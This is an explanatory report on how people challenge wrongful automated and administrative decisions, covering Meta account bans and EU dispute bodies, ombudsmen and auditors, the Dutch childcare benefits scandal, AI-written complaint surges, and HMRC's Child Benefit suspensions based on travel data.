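Appeals Centre Europe does not take disputes about child sexual abuse material. To review them, a private reviewer would have to receive images that are illegal to possess. But many of the people who contacted the BBC said Meta had falsely accused them of this kind of offence.

The two BBC reports describe eight banned users. Meta had accused two of them, Lucia and Ryan, of violating its child exploitation policy, but neither lived in the EU, so they could not have used the Centre anyway. Boussihmed was the only one of the eight in an EU country. Meta banned her for account integrity, which the Centre does not exclude, and the Centre began taking account disputes two months after her ban, within its six-month limit.

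Where these eight people lived was a greater barrier than the exclusion. The exclusion could still matter a great deal for EU users as a whole. The Centre turned away almost 9,000 account disputes for all reasons, including missing information, but its figures do not show how many involved child abuse. It is also unclear which cases the exclusion covers. Meta's policy covers exploitation and nudity as well as abuse material, and Lucia suspected that software had reacted to a picture of her and an adult friend in bikini tops.

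Other dispute bodies may be able to help. The European Commission lists ADR Point in Greece as certified for "offenses to minors" and a Hungarian body for all types of dispute, but certification would not give either the power to obtain the evidence from Meta. The Centre also excludes hacked accounts, so it can't help people whose accounts were used by a stranger to break the rules.

### Why platforms may not cooperate

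Platforms remove too many accounts to give every user a hearing. McConnell reports in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year. If a careful check took ten minutes, a person would need about 167,000 hours to check a million bans. If users appealed 5% of those bans, checking only the appealed ones would take about 8,300 hours.

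Many banned accounts do not belong to real people. Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues point out in *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* that one person with a script can create hundreds of accounts a second, while human review is expensive. They are members of the Integrity Institute, a group of people who work on platform safety. They would accept bulk bans for automated accounts, but want a person to review every permanent ban on an established account run by a human. If appeals were easy to file, spammers could abuse them too, by disputing hundreds of bans and leaving the platform to answer each one.

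This is a good argument against human review of every ban, but a weaker defence of Meta's record with the Centre. The 4,600 eligible disputes arrived over ten months, or about 15 a day. The Centre had already screened them, and users had supplied the details the platforms had agreed would identify the content.

Privacy also makes bans difficult to review, because the evidence may include private messages or pictures of other people who have not agreed to let an outside body see them. YouTube first sent the Centre content after the two had finalised a data-sharing agreement. But Meta shared the posts in about 500 disputes over content it had removed, so privacy alone is unlikely to explain why it shared so little about accounts.

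A better explanation may be that what Appeals Centre Europe requests, the last piece of content that broke the rules, does not always exist. Meta may ban an account because of many small violations over a year, or because of its name and profile picture. Platforms sometimes send the user's profile description instead. The Centre considers this of little use, but it may be the evidence the Centre needs if the profile was the reason for the ban. *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026) describes talks between platforms, dispute bodies and regulators to settle what platforms should provide. Hughes runs the Centre and was previously the Oversight Board's founding director.

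The two sides also disagree about what the law covers. Some platforms have told the Centre that Article 21 does not cover bans for repeatedly sharing prohibited content, which the Centre rejects. YouTube argues that none of the DSA applies to comments. However, *DSA Recommendations on out-of-court dispute settlement bodies* (2024), guidance from the technology trade association CCIA Europe, describes Article 21 as covering decisions about users' accounts, including suspensions.

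### The Oversight Board's first account case

Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about individual posts. The Board had no authority over account bans until Meta invited it to review one as a pilot. The Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, published on 4 June 2026, concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. Meta banned the account permanently, and the Board upheld the ban because the posts were credible threats of violence.

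The journalist, like the people who went to the BBC, succeeded by going outside the usual channels. Meta acted on the threats only after she complained to employees she knew. The Board warned that a user without such contacts would have had no recourse.

It also found Meta's rules on bans confusing. A single "egregious" violation can end an account immediately, while lesser violations earn "strikes," and enough strikes lead to a ban. Meta listed the threshold for a 30-day restriction as five strikes on one page and ten on another. On Instagram, the only penalty short of a ban was losing the ability to broadcast live, which only users with more than 1,000 followers had.

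The Board said that an appeal will not be effective if it only runs the decision through the same automated process again. The same problem arises when internal reviewers see the same record and apply the same rule. The Board wanted users to be able to give written reasons and human reviewers to prioritize borderline cases, especially those in which one violation had led to a ban.

More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Many came from people who said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation content or had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board could not rule on any of these complaints because it has no mandate to hear users' account appeals. It also made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot, but it set out principles for the whole industry and said it expected to make recommendations in later account cases.

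Meta therefore had no recommendations to accept or reject. In its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, it had already presented the pilot as a gain for transparency and "account appealability". McConnell, who sits on the Board, gives Meta credit for launching an AI support assistant in 2026 that helps users see why Meta removed their content and how to appeal.

Meta has since sent the Board another account case, announced in the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). The account's profile picture showed Romanian fascist leaders, and its name included a racial slur. The user did not appeal the ban. Meta chose both cases, and neither account holder asked the Board for help. The cases can show how Meta treats serious offenders, but they reveal little about how it treats people like Lucia.

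### A better appeal form

EU regulators have done more to change Meta's own appeals. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain an appeal or supply evidence. It also criticised the platforms' process for reporting illegal content. Meta denied breaking the law, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act*.

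Meta later offered changes, which the European Commission made legally binding on 30 November 2026 (*Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to add a text box to its appeal form and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). These basic features are due almost three years after the Commission opened its proceedings in April 2024.

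The new form should help people whose appeal depends on information that Meta doesn't have, such as proof that they own a page. It will help less when someone doesn't know which post caused the ban. Meta hadn't told the user which post it was in any of the cases the BBC described in its later report. The form also doesn't make Meta send evidence to dispute bodies.

Martha Dimitratou, who runs the campaign group Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to say who will check the new evidence and how much of that work it will automate. Her group has recorded more than 700 complaints of online censorship across Europe in 2026, according to *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of its case did not mean Meta now complied with all the rules on reporting content. No EU proceedings on Meta's content moderation or complaint routes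 remain open.

Mistaken bans have continued. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that users could often appeal only through more AI. In October Meta blocked the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement against Donald Trump. Meta blamed technical glitches for removals linked to the movement, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026). *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that critics suspect censorship because the bans often hit queer and progressive accounts. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a glitch or a policy caused a ban while Meta keeps the evidence to itself. Meta expects better technology to reduce its mistakes, and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the rollout of more advanced AI systems for enforcement.

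### What other companies publish

Some companies reverse many decisions through their ordinary appeal forms, without an outside reviewer. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, granted 3,488 user appeals under Article 20 and rejected 3,935 between July and December 2025, according to its *Appeals by Reporters*. Excluding duplicates, 47% of the appeals succeeded. These appeals cover moderation decisions of all kinds, so the success rate for account bans alone may be different.

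AI companies ban users too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes counts of the accounts it bans, the appeals it receives and the bans it reverses. But when a company judges appeals against its own decisions, a low reversal rate could mean either that the bans were accurate or that the reviewers repeated the original mistakes.

Independent review could help tell these apart, but users of AI services may have no right to it. Article 21 applies to online platforms, which make their users' posts available to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot does not obviously fit that description, so someone who loses an AI account may only be able to appeal to the company or go to court.

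## What ombudsmen and auditors can correct

Appeals Centre Europe usually has to rule on account bans without seeing the evidence. Most ombudsmen can demand an organisation's files, so they seldom have that problem, but few can order a remedy.

Staff at Britain's Public Service Ombudsman first check that the office has the power to take a complaint and that the person has already complained to the organisation. A caseworker then gathers records from both sides and decides whether poor administration caused an injustice. If it did, the office recommends a remedy, such as an apology, a payment or a change in procedure. About six months later, it asks whether the organisation has done what it agreed to.

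### Settling complaints and looking for patterns

The legal scholars Carol Harlow and Richard Rawlings describe an ombudsman's two roles as "fire-fighting", which is settling one person's complaint, and "fire-watching", which is looking across complaints for the fault that keeps producing them. Fire-watching can lead to correcting the system. In *The surplus value of the ombudsman*, Ten Berge and Langbroek (2005) compared Dutch ombudsmen with administrative courts and concluded that ombudsmen not only fill gaps left by the courts but also protect citizens in a distinct way and help government work better.

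Unlike the tribunal, an ombudsman investigating how the department treated Marian could ask how many other claimants the matching program had mixed up.

The two roles compete for the same staff. In March 2026 the office's chief executive, Rebecca Hilsenrath, told the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee that she expected about 3,400 complaints to be waiting for a caseworker by the end of that month (*The work and performance of the PHSO*, 2026; PHSO was the office's name until October). The number of complaints that led to an investigation had risen by more than 25% in a year.

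Since April 2025 the office has scored complaints out of ten to decide which to investigate. Staff consider how badly the person suffered, whether something such as a disability made the injustice worse, whether the issue matters to the wider public, and whether it looks systemic. At first they investigated complaints that scored three or more, but in November they raised the minimum to four. That excluded, for example, a person in moderate pain whose operation was delayed. In February they decided against raising it to five, because a complaint that scores four can involve a death the family thinks was avoidable. The Treasury has since agreed to pay for more caseworkers, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Paula Sussex, PHSO Ombudsman and Chair on follow-up written evidence* (2026).

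The office began by scoring only complaints about the National Health Service (NHS), but it has decided to score those about government departments too. This could make it harder for an unknown software fault to get attention. The office treats earlier attention from Parliament or the media as one sign of wider public importance, so publicity can help a complaint qualify. Marian's complaint might look like a single mix-up unless other people had reported the same thing. The office does keep data from the complaints it turns away, and it is building tools to search that data for patterns.

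### What different offices can do

| Office | How a case starts | Own-initiative investigations? | Can it demand files? | Must the organisation comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Service Ombudsman (UK) | Complaint, through an MP if about a government department | No | Yes | No |
| National Ombudsman (Netherlands) | Direct complaint | Yes | Yes | No |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman (Australia) | Direct complaint | Yes | Yes | No |
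| Financial Ombudsman Service (UK) | Direct complaint | No | Yes | Yes, if the customer accepts the decision |

An ombudsman's power to investigate on its own initiative matters most where few people complain. It also lets the ombudsman follow the evidence beyond the original question. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman announced that it had widened its investigation of the Targeted Compliance Framework four months after opening it, in light of information from the agencies (Anderson, 2025, *Ombudsman update on investigation into the Targeted Compliance Framework*). The announcement gave no details, because the office investigates in private. Privacy may make officials more candid, but because of it, people still losing money may not learn of a suspected fault until the final report.

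The ombudsmen for Wales and Northern Ireland have this power too. The Public Service Ombudsman would need new legislation to get it for government departments, and in March 2026 the government told MPs it had no plans to amend the 1967 Act, according to Parallel Parliament. Health cases, which don't need an MP's referral, make up about 85% of the office's work. The referral rule may partly explain why there are few government cases, but the NHS also treats a very large number of people, and tribunals deal with many disputes about government decisions.

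The Financial Ombudsman Service handles disputes between customers and firms such as banks and insurers. If a customer accepts its final decision, the firm must comply, up to a financial limit. Unlike a government department, an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim therefore can't treat an ombudsman's ruling as advice. A customer who rejects the decision can still go to court.

Even binding decisions may correct only single cases. In the 2000s British banks sold payment protection insurance to many people who did not need it or could not claim on it. The Financial Ombudsman Service upheld many complaints, but some banks kept rejecting similar ones. In 2010 the financial regulator told firms to look for the causes of complaints and consider compensating customers who had not complained. The banks challenged these rules in court and lost in 2011. Firms eventually paid about £38 billion. The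 ombudsman's rulings supplied much of the evidence, but the banks did not apply them widely until the regulator and the court forced them to.

### Why organisations usually comply

Sussex told MPs that organisations complied with 99% of her office's recommendations. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman (2025) reported the same rate for complaints about adult care in England. These figures suggest that an ombudsman rarely needs the power to give orders.

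Organisations comply partly because they help to shape the recommendations. Sussex described "a lot of back and forth" before the two sides agree on what must and can be done. This negotiation may also keep the recommendations modest. The compliance rate does not show whether the fault has been fixed. Hilsenrath said the office now checks whether an organisation has taken the promised step, and that it wants to start checking whether the step improved the service.

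A compliance rate also gives every recommendation the same weight. Suppose an ombudsman makes 1,000 recommendations to an agency. The agency accepts 999 of them, each to pay one person £500, and rejects one to pay three million people £1,000 each. The compliance rate is 99.9%, but the agency pays less than 0.02% of the money recommended.

The dispute over women's state pension age is somewhat similar. In March 2024 the ombudsman recommended paying each affected woman £1,000 to £2,950, which the government said could cost up to £10.5 billion. The government later rejected the recommendation. In April 2026 the minister Torsten Bell defended the refusal, saying that the government had examined the findings closely and given detailed reasons, according to Parallel Parliament. It is hard to tell how unusual the refusal was. Parallel Parliament also records that when an MP asked how often the government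 had rejected compensation since 2010, the Cabinet Office replied that it kept no central record of the ombudsman's recommendations.

Sussex also cited the share of complaints the office fully or partly upholds, about 60%, as evidence that it does not favour the organisations it investigates. The critics' group PHSOtheFACTS objects in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from PHSOtheFACTS on the PHSO's oral evidence session* (2026) that this rate covers only the 722 complaints that received a detailed investigation, under 2% of all the office's decisions. Staff resolve or close many others earlier, sometimes for good reason, but the 60% figure, like an overturn rate, describes a selected group and is weak evidence about the rest.

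*Coercion, Cooperation and Control* (Hertogh, 2001) compared how the Dutch administrative courts and the National Ombudsman influenced government policy. The courts used coercion, issuing binding judgments from a distance, while the ombudsman worked with officials, discussing problems and recommending changes. Hertogh found that the ombudsman's approach generally had more effect on policy, which offers some support for persuasion.

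This is surprising if compliance depends mainly on the threat of punishment, but an ombudsman can talk to officials about the procedure itself. A court may annul a decision without explaining how the agency should organise its work, and officials can sometimes make the same decision again with better reasons. Talking works less well if officials have decided to defend the procedure. In Robodebt, for example, they misled the ombudsman and treated the wording of the report as negotiable.

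### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Both kinds of control failed for years in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the state wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or reclaimed far too much from them. Toeslagen, the tax administration's benefits office, pays working parents an advance towards childcare costs. Parents must later prove that they used the hours of care they claimed and paid every bill. For years Toeslagen could reclaim a whole year's benefit from parents who had not paid or documented a small part of their costs.

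The ombudsman's best-known investigation of the affair concerned a single childminding agency. In 2012 and 2013 Toeslagen received signs of possible benefit abuse. Inspectors visited 20 childminders, found gaps in many of their records and advised Toeslagen to ask each parent for evidence. In July 2014 Toeslagen told about 232 families that it would stop their benefit from September, and only then asked them for evidence.

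Officials, not software, picked out this agency. Toeslagen also used a risk-scoring program to choose which applications to check. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the program's use of applicants' nationality had been discriminatory.

Stopping the money first created a trap. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €800 a month and the benefit covers €600. She pays every bill through August. Then the benefit stops, and she can't afford the €3,200 for September to December. If she keeps her child in care, she goes into debt to the childcare agency. Toeslagen then decides that she has not paid her costs for the full year, so she must also repay the €4,800 she received for the first eight months.

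In February 2016 a lawyer complained to the National Ombudsman that Toeslagen was taking too long over seven objections from three clients, and said many other people had the same problem. The ombudsman widened the inquiry to all 232 families. Van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder reported the results in August 2017 in *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("not a power play but fair play"). Parents had filed 390 objections, but Toeslagen had not told them in its decisions which documents were missing, so they struggled to argue their case. In 41% of the objections, Toeslagen missed the legal deadline by an average of 18 months.

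The investigators found Toeslagen's actions disproportionate. They made four recommendations:

- Follow the procedure that the law laid down before stopping a benefit.
- Tell parents exactly which evidence is missing.
- Apologise to the parents and compensate them for the distress.
- Recheck rejected objections and open appeals against a recent ruling of the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, which had condemned the way Toeslagen reclaimed the first eight months.

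The last of these was an attempt at system correction. Under it, Toeslagen was to apply one family's victory to other families without waiting for them to ask, but only if the parents had supplied all the required documents.

### A formal yes and a limited remedy

In its reply that November, the Belastingdienst (2017), the Dutch tax administration, said it was following the recommendations. It admitted that it had focused too much on preventing abuse and too little on parents. In July 2016, it had already stopped ending benefits during investigations, although it could still suspend payments. It was also rechecking closed cases, and about half of the parents turned out to be entitled to some or all of the money. In its view, the rest were not.

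The response on apologies and compensation was much weaker. The tax administration cited, as examples, apologies to parents who had won an objection or appeal. It offered more time to prove payment and easier repayment plans, but no general payment for distress. Parents who thought they had suffered damage could file a written request, so a remedy again depended on knowing how to ask for one. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang de juridische gevolgen van excuses aan burgers* (2017), an internal note written a month after the ombudsman's report, dealt with the legal consequences of apologising.

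Staff from the ombudsman's office and the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, met in January 2018. A letter from the Belastingdienst (2018) shows that in April the ombudsman was still requesting information about the apologies and the number of appeals. Later, the Council of State ruled in favour of another of the families. According to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, the ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, then urged Menno Snel, the junior finance minister, to find a solution for all the families.

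Members of parliament also applied pressure. Pieter Omtzigt had asked about the Council of State's ruling in 2017, and in March 2018 MPs sent Snel questions about the follow-up to the ombudsman's report (Tweede Kamer, 2018). In a debate about a year later, one MP told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that it had taken six sets of parliamentary questions, a report from the ombudsman and another from the children's ombudsman to get an apology.

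From 2018, journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws investigated the affair, often using internal documents. Omtzigt and another MP, Renske Leijten, used the journalists' findings to demand more information. Snel resigned in December 2019. A year later, a parliamentary committee found in its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed ministers and officials, parliament for passing a harsh law, and the administrative courts for upholding its harsh application for years. The Council of State had changed its reading of the law only in October 2019. The government resigned in January 2021.

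The state then promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. About 68,000 people had applied when applications closed at the end of 2023, and the state has recognised more than 40,000 of them. Many have claimed further damages, which require an assessment of each family's losses. The European Commission (2023) recommended that all the authorities involved continue their work on the affair. Redress was still incomplete at the start of 2026, more than 11 years after Toeslagen stopped the 232 families' benefit.

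### Did the 2017 report fail?

The report largely failed as a remedy. The families did not get the compensation it recommended until much greater pressure had built up. Toeslagen had already made the most important change in procedure 13 months before the report came out. That change came five months after the lawyer's complaint, so the investigation may have contributed to it, but the court cases may have too.

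The report was more useful as evidence. An official with access to the files had found that Toeslagen acted before it checked and then left parents without an answer. Ministers could no longer dismiss this as an allegation by aggrieved claimants or their lawyer. The report also gave MPs four specific recommendations to ask about, and the government had to reply in writing. When the parliamentary committee called witnesses in 2020, it listed the report among the subjects to discuss.

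It is hard to know how much the later pressure depended on the ombudsman's work. Omtzigt was also working from the Council of State's ruling, and journalists had their own sources, so the affair might have become a scandal anyway, though perhaps more slowly.

The investigation also covered only 232 families at one agency, although the same practices had harmed tens of thousands of people. The ombudsman had reason to suspect a wider problem, because a 2016 report had criticised a similar action that left 3,745 families waiting three to six months for another benefit. Van Zutphen called the resemblance worrying. The office could have used its own-initiative powers to examine all of Toeslagen's fraud investigations. Hertogh's finding that cooperation works may still hold for ordinary faults, but correcting this one meant admitting that a whole anti-fraud policy had gone wrong.

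### How audit offices differ

An audit office can investigate a programme without receiving a complaint. Its staff choose a subject, obtain the agency's records, and examine whether the programme spends money lawfully and achieves its purpose. They can therefore find a fault even if every victim has given up or never noticed it. The US Government Accountability Office, for example, reported on the 100,000 eligible Texans who lost Medicaid, and Britain's National Audit Office has examined the suspended Child Benefit payments.

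Audit offices usually report to parliament and cannot order an agency to change a decision. They do not settle individual cases, so a claimant who writes to the National Audit Office may help it choose a subject but will not get her money back. Unlike many inspectorates, audit offices are independent. According to SGI's *Horizontal Accountability*, Dutch inspectorates are part of ministries, and a minister can tell them to leave out certain subjects or can withhold their research budget.

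The questions an auditor asks also affect which errors are found. An auditor who asks only how much an agency has overpaid may push it towards harsher checks, which can produce more wrong refusals. The Belastingdienst defended its treatment of the 232 families partly by pointing to the political alarm over benefit fraud in 2013. Auditors can reduce this risk by counting the people an agency wrongly refused as well as those it wrongly paid.

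### Complaints written with AI

In 2026 many ombudsmen were struggling with too many complaints, after long worrying that too few people complain. The European Ombudsman handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, 54% more than the year before, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026). Demand on Scotland's public services ombudsman, SPSO, rose by 31% in 2025–26.

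AI tools can increase complaints by writing them and by telling people where to send them. The European Ombudsman attributed part of its increase in complaints to tools that suggested the office to people looking for help. The number of inquiries it opened rose less, by 19%. Many of the extra complaints may have fallen outside its powers or lacked substance, though limited staff could also explain the gap.

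AI is only one cause of the rise in complaints. The Property Ombudsman, which deals with complaints about estate and letting agents in Britain, received over 50% more of them in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. The office also attributed the increase to housing reform and greater awareness of consumer rights (Loc, 2026, *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*). Sussex's office has commissioned research into its own increase in complaints and suspects that worse public services and falling trust have contributed.

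The broadest survey is *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), which collected 84 cases in 11 countries where a government service came under strain and officials or other credible sources blamed AI. In 87% of the cases, people had used language models to write text with little effort. Requests had become longer or more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%. Some letters to German social courts ran to over 4,000 pages. The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the surges, and some of them began before ChatGPT was released in 2022.

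Many of these people may have good cases. Hilsenrath told MPs that AI adds real value by helping people complain and go to tribunals. It makes it easier to understand a letter and draft a reply, two steps where people with good cases often give up. But Hilsenrath also said that a caseworker who rejects a complaint may get a 20-page challenge half an hour later, often citing irrelevant law. Mark Buck, the chief executive of GSI Group, raises a similar objection on behalf of financial firms. His article *The five-minute complaint and the five-day investigation* (2026) argues that these documents can be far more complex than their evidence justifies.

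### How offices have responded

Some offices have limited how people can contact them. In April 2026 Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who hears appeals from people refused environmental information, stopped accepting appeals by email, so people must now use a web form or the post. According to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026), officials hoped the form's word limit would reduce long AI-generated appeals and make the real argument easier to find.

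Emails show that some officials had doubts about the change. One pointed out that people could paste AI text into the form. Others worried about people who were not "tech savvy" and about the office's equality duties. The article describes the office as bombarded with AI material, but one official wrote that it had not yet seen "a great deal" of such appeals and expected more. The office says that AI correspondence has increased significantly and is often inaccurate or irrelevant, but that it has no evidence of automated appeals. It also says disabled people can get help. Appellants already had to pay €50, which should deter mass filing but may also deter people with little money.

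Other offices have tried or planned milder measures. Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked people to send "something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*). Britain's information regulator, the ICO, advised public bodies on handling AI-written freedom of information requests (*New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests*, 2026). The Public Service Ombudsman planned to suggest questions that complainants could put to an AI tool, so that their drafts would cover what caseworkers need to know.

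Schmitz and colleagues found that governments added obstacles, such as fees or limits on access, in 17% of the cases they studied, and introduced their own AI tools in 25%. They expect obstacles to become the usual response because a government can add them quickly, whereas redesigning a service takes years. Obstacles tend to deter poorer people and those less comfortable with technology, who may have the most to lose from a wrong decision, while people who use AI to file hundreds of requests may find a way around them.

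Rationing can also be hidden. The Public Service Ombudsman raised its threshold for investigating complaints because demand had grown, and Hilsenrath agreed with an MP that the office might accept a complaint now and reject an identical one six months later. If AI helps twice as many people complain but the office can investigate no more cases than before, the office will correct few additional decisions.

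mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) recommends looking for collective solutions instead of recreating the old obstacles. An ombudsman who received 500 complaints about one matching program could investigate the program once and ask the department to repair every affected case. Finding such a group may become harder, though, if people use the same few AI tools to write their complaints. Two letters may share phrases and legal arguments because the same model drafted them, while two people harmed by the same fault may describe it quite differently. Staff would need to compare the decisions and the data behind them, not just the wording of the complaints.

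## What publicity adds, and what it costs

Journalists sometimes spot the common cause of scattered complaints before an ombudsman does, because people who read about a wrong decision affecting a stranger recognise their own case. Publicity also brings a case to people with more power. The clerk who answers Marian's call cannot change a matching program, but the department's most senior official can, and MPs may be asking why that official hasn't done so. An agency can sit on a private complaint for six months with almost no consequences, but publicity adds pressure to act sooner because every extra week of bad headlines hurts its ministers.

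Britain's Child Benefit suspensions of 2025 are unusually well documented, because the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) includes weekly figures from HMRC, the tax authority that pays the benefit.

### The check that HMRC dropped

About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit. HMRC may not hear from a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday, so it can keep paying for years after the family has moved abroad. In 2021 it began discussing with the Home Office, the interior ministry, whether travel records could identify these families. The records had known gaps. They showed who intended to fly, so a parent who cancelled at the last minute appeared to have left. HMRC at first used only flight data, so a family that flew out and took the ferry home appeared never to have returned. The Home Office warned that the records could not establish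 where anyone lived.

HMRC ran a pilot in 2024 with a random sample of 200,000 Child Benefit claimants. After a few simple exclusions, 4,183 of them seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then checked the payroll system for signs that these people still had jobs in Britain, and removed 527 from the list. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 and asked them for proof of residence. It judged 61% ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries, and officials considered the pilot a success. But HMRC had also suspended payments to 1,411 families who were entitled to them.

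The pilot gave early evidence of a problem in Northern Ireland, where many people fly from Dublin and cross a land border without passport checks. The program flagged 129 families there, but only 28 had left, according to The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate*. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, later told MPs that there may have been too few Northern Irish cases for the problem to show. Advice NI, a charity that HMRC funds to advise claimants, said it would have warned of the risk had it known about the scheme.

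At a workshop in May 2025, staff decided to move the payroll check from the start of the process to the end. The experienced staff HMRC had planned to use were not yet available, and the check required more judgement than HMRC expected of their temporary replacements. Nobody formally assessed how the change would affect eligible families. The workshop also approved a 14-page letter, with more than 70 questions, for anyone who had travelled to a country in the European Economic Area. HMRC believes most people in the rollout received this version.

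Another change happened by accident when the Home Office searched five years of travel records instead of 12 months, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. As a result, the program could flag a parent for an absence that ended before the child was born. A cross-government board had approved the data sharing, but its remit did not cover what HMRC did with the matches, and HMRC did not tell the board about the planned changes.

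HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff made each decision to suspend payments. OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, nevertheless treats the matching program as an AI system. The case counts as automated enforcement here because software picked out the families. Staff approval gave those families little protection once HMRC had removed the check for evidence that the match was wrong.

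### The weekly figures

The rollout began slowly in August 2025 and expanded from mid-September. By the end of October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

| Week beginning | New enquiries | Calls from claimants | Calls per 100 open enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | 431 | 14 | 2 |
| 8 September | 268 | 141 | 8 |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 403 | 8 |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 1,131 | 13 |
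| 13 October | 4,599 | 2,156 | 13 |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 2,798 | 13 |
| 27 October | 743 | 3,205 | 16 |
| 3 November | 0 | 2,803 | 19 |

HMRC had expected more calls as it opened more enquiries, but from the end of September calls grew faster than the caseload. It says it realised around mid-October that it had to act. The total number of formal complaints about Child Benefit did not rise, so it gave no such warning. That total covers all 6.9 million families, and the suspensions affected only about one in 290 of them. A parent who phones to get her money back may also never file a complaint.

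Phoning HMRC often achieved little. The Detail's *HMRC crackdown wrongly targets Northern Irish families using Dublin Airport* (2025) describes "Maria", a Belfast mother with a full-time job, who flew to Italy in May and came home through Dublin. She told HMRC that her tax records would show she still worked in Northern Ireland, but staff said they had no authority to excuse her from sending the documents. HMRC therefore already had the fact that would have cleared her in its own records, but the person on the phone could not use it.

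The Detail, a Belfast news site, broke the story in late October, and The Irish Times followed on 26 October with *Northern Irish parents have child support payments frozen in error* (2025). HMRC apologised to what it called a small number of customers in Northern Ireland. Then parents in England came forward. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reported that Simon Pilbrow had flown to Vienna and back through Heathrow in 2023, Michael Boylan's family had come home from France by ferry, and James Willis had been to his sister's funeral in Ireland. HMRC told Willis that reinstatement could take ten weeks after it received his documents.

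Any one of these cases could have passed for an isolated mix-up, but together they showed that the travel records missed people's return journeys in several ways and that the problem was national. HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October. By mid-November it had run a simpler payroll check on the open cases and restored 5,327 payments automatically. It let other claimants confirm by phone that they lived in Britain, gave them four more weeks to reply, apologised, and offered compensation to people who could show loss or distress.

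### Did the press end the suspensions?

Some evidence suggests that HMRC would have acted without the press. Calls had been rising for weeks before the first story. By the time the story broke, HMRC had also checked employment records and restored 134 payments in Northern Ireland, according to the BBC's *'Flawed' HMRC system stops hundreds of child benefit payments*. But journalists usually ask for comment before they publish, so HMRC may have done some of this work after hearing from them.

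Other evidence suggests that press coverage prompted HMRC to act. HMRC says it had already seen the need to act by the week beginning 20 October, but it opened more enquiries that week than in any other and stopped only after the stories appeared. Some of the enquiry letters may already have been on their way, but HMRC could have stopped sending them sooner if it had grasped the problem.

MPs' involvement also makes the effect of publicity harder to isolate. Dáire Hughes, a Sinn Féin MP, was representing 14 of the families, and he and his colleagues had written to ministers before the first story. The National Audit Office says the problem came to light through claimants' calls and representations from MPs. Calls, MPs' letters and news reports all increased within a few weeks of one another, and the news probably prompted more calls. Most likely, callers and MPs alerted HMRC to the fault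 and publicity made stopping urgent, but the timing cannot prove this.

Appeals played almost no part. Claimants could ask for mandatory reconsideration only after HMRC had ended their claim, and it ended few claims before January. Even so, HMRC began correcting its system within weeks, whereas the Australian government kept Robodebt going for 32 months after the first tribunal ruling against it. HMRC had less to defend, since it only had to admit an operational mistake when it restored a payroll check. The Australian government could not give up income averaging without admitting that a whole programme was unlawful.

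### How many suspensions were wrong?

By April 2026, HMRC had cleared 14,156 of the 23,794 claimants (59%). It had confirmed 8,829 as eligible and cleared the other 5,327 because payroll records showed a British job. It had found 38% ineligible, and 3% of cases were still open. John-Paul Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, gave the Treasury Committee slightly later figures of about 14,400 eligible and 9,300 ineligible. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 claimants (90%) were eligible.

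These figures may overstate the number of wrong suspensions. A phone call is weaker evidence than a bank statement, and the National Audit Office thinks the easier process probably let more people keep the benefit. In the pilot, 54% of the people HMRC investigated were ineligible. If the same was true of the rollout, more than 3,000 people kept a benefit they should have lost. However, the two groups are not fully comparable, because HMRC searched a longer period in the rollout and used a different payroll check.

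HMRC ends payments to people who do not reply, so the ineligible total may also include some who were living in Britain but missed the letter or gave up on the form. That total fell from 9,600 in February to 9,300 in July as mandatory reconsiderations reversed some decisions.

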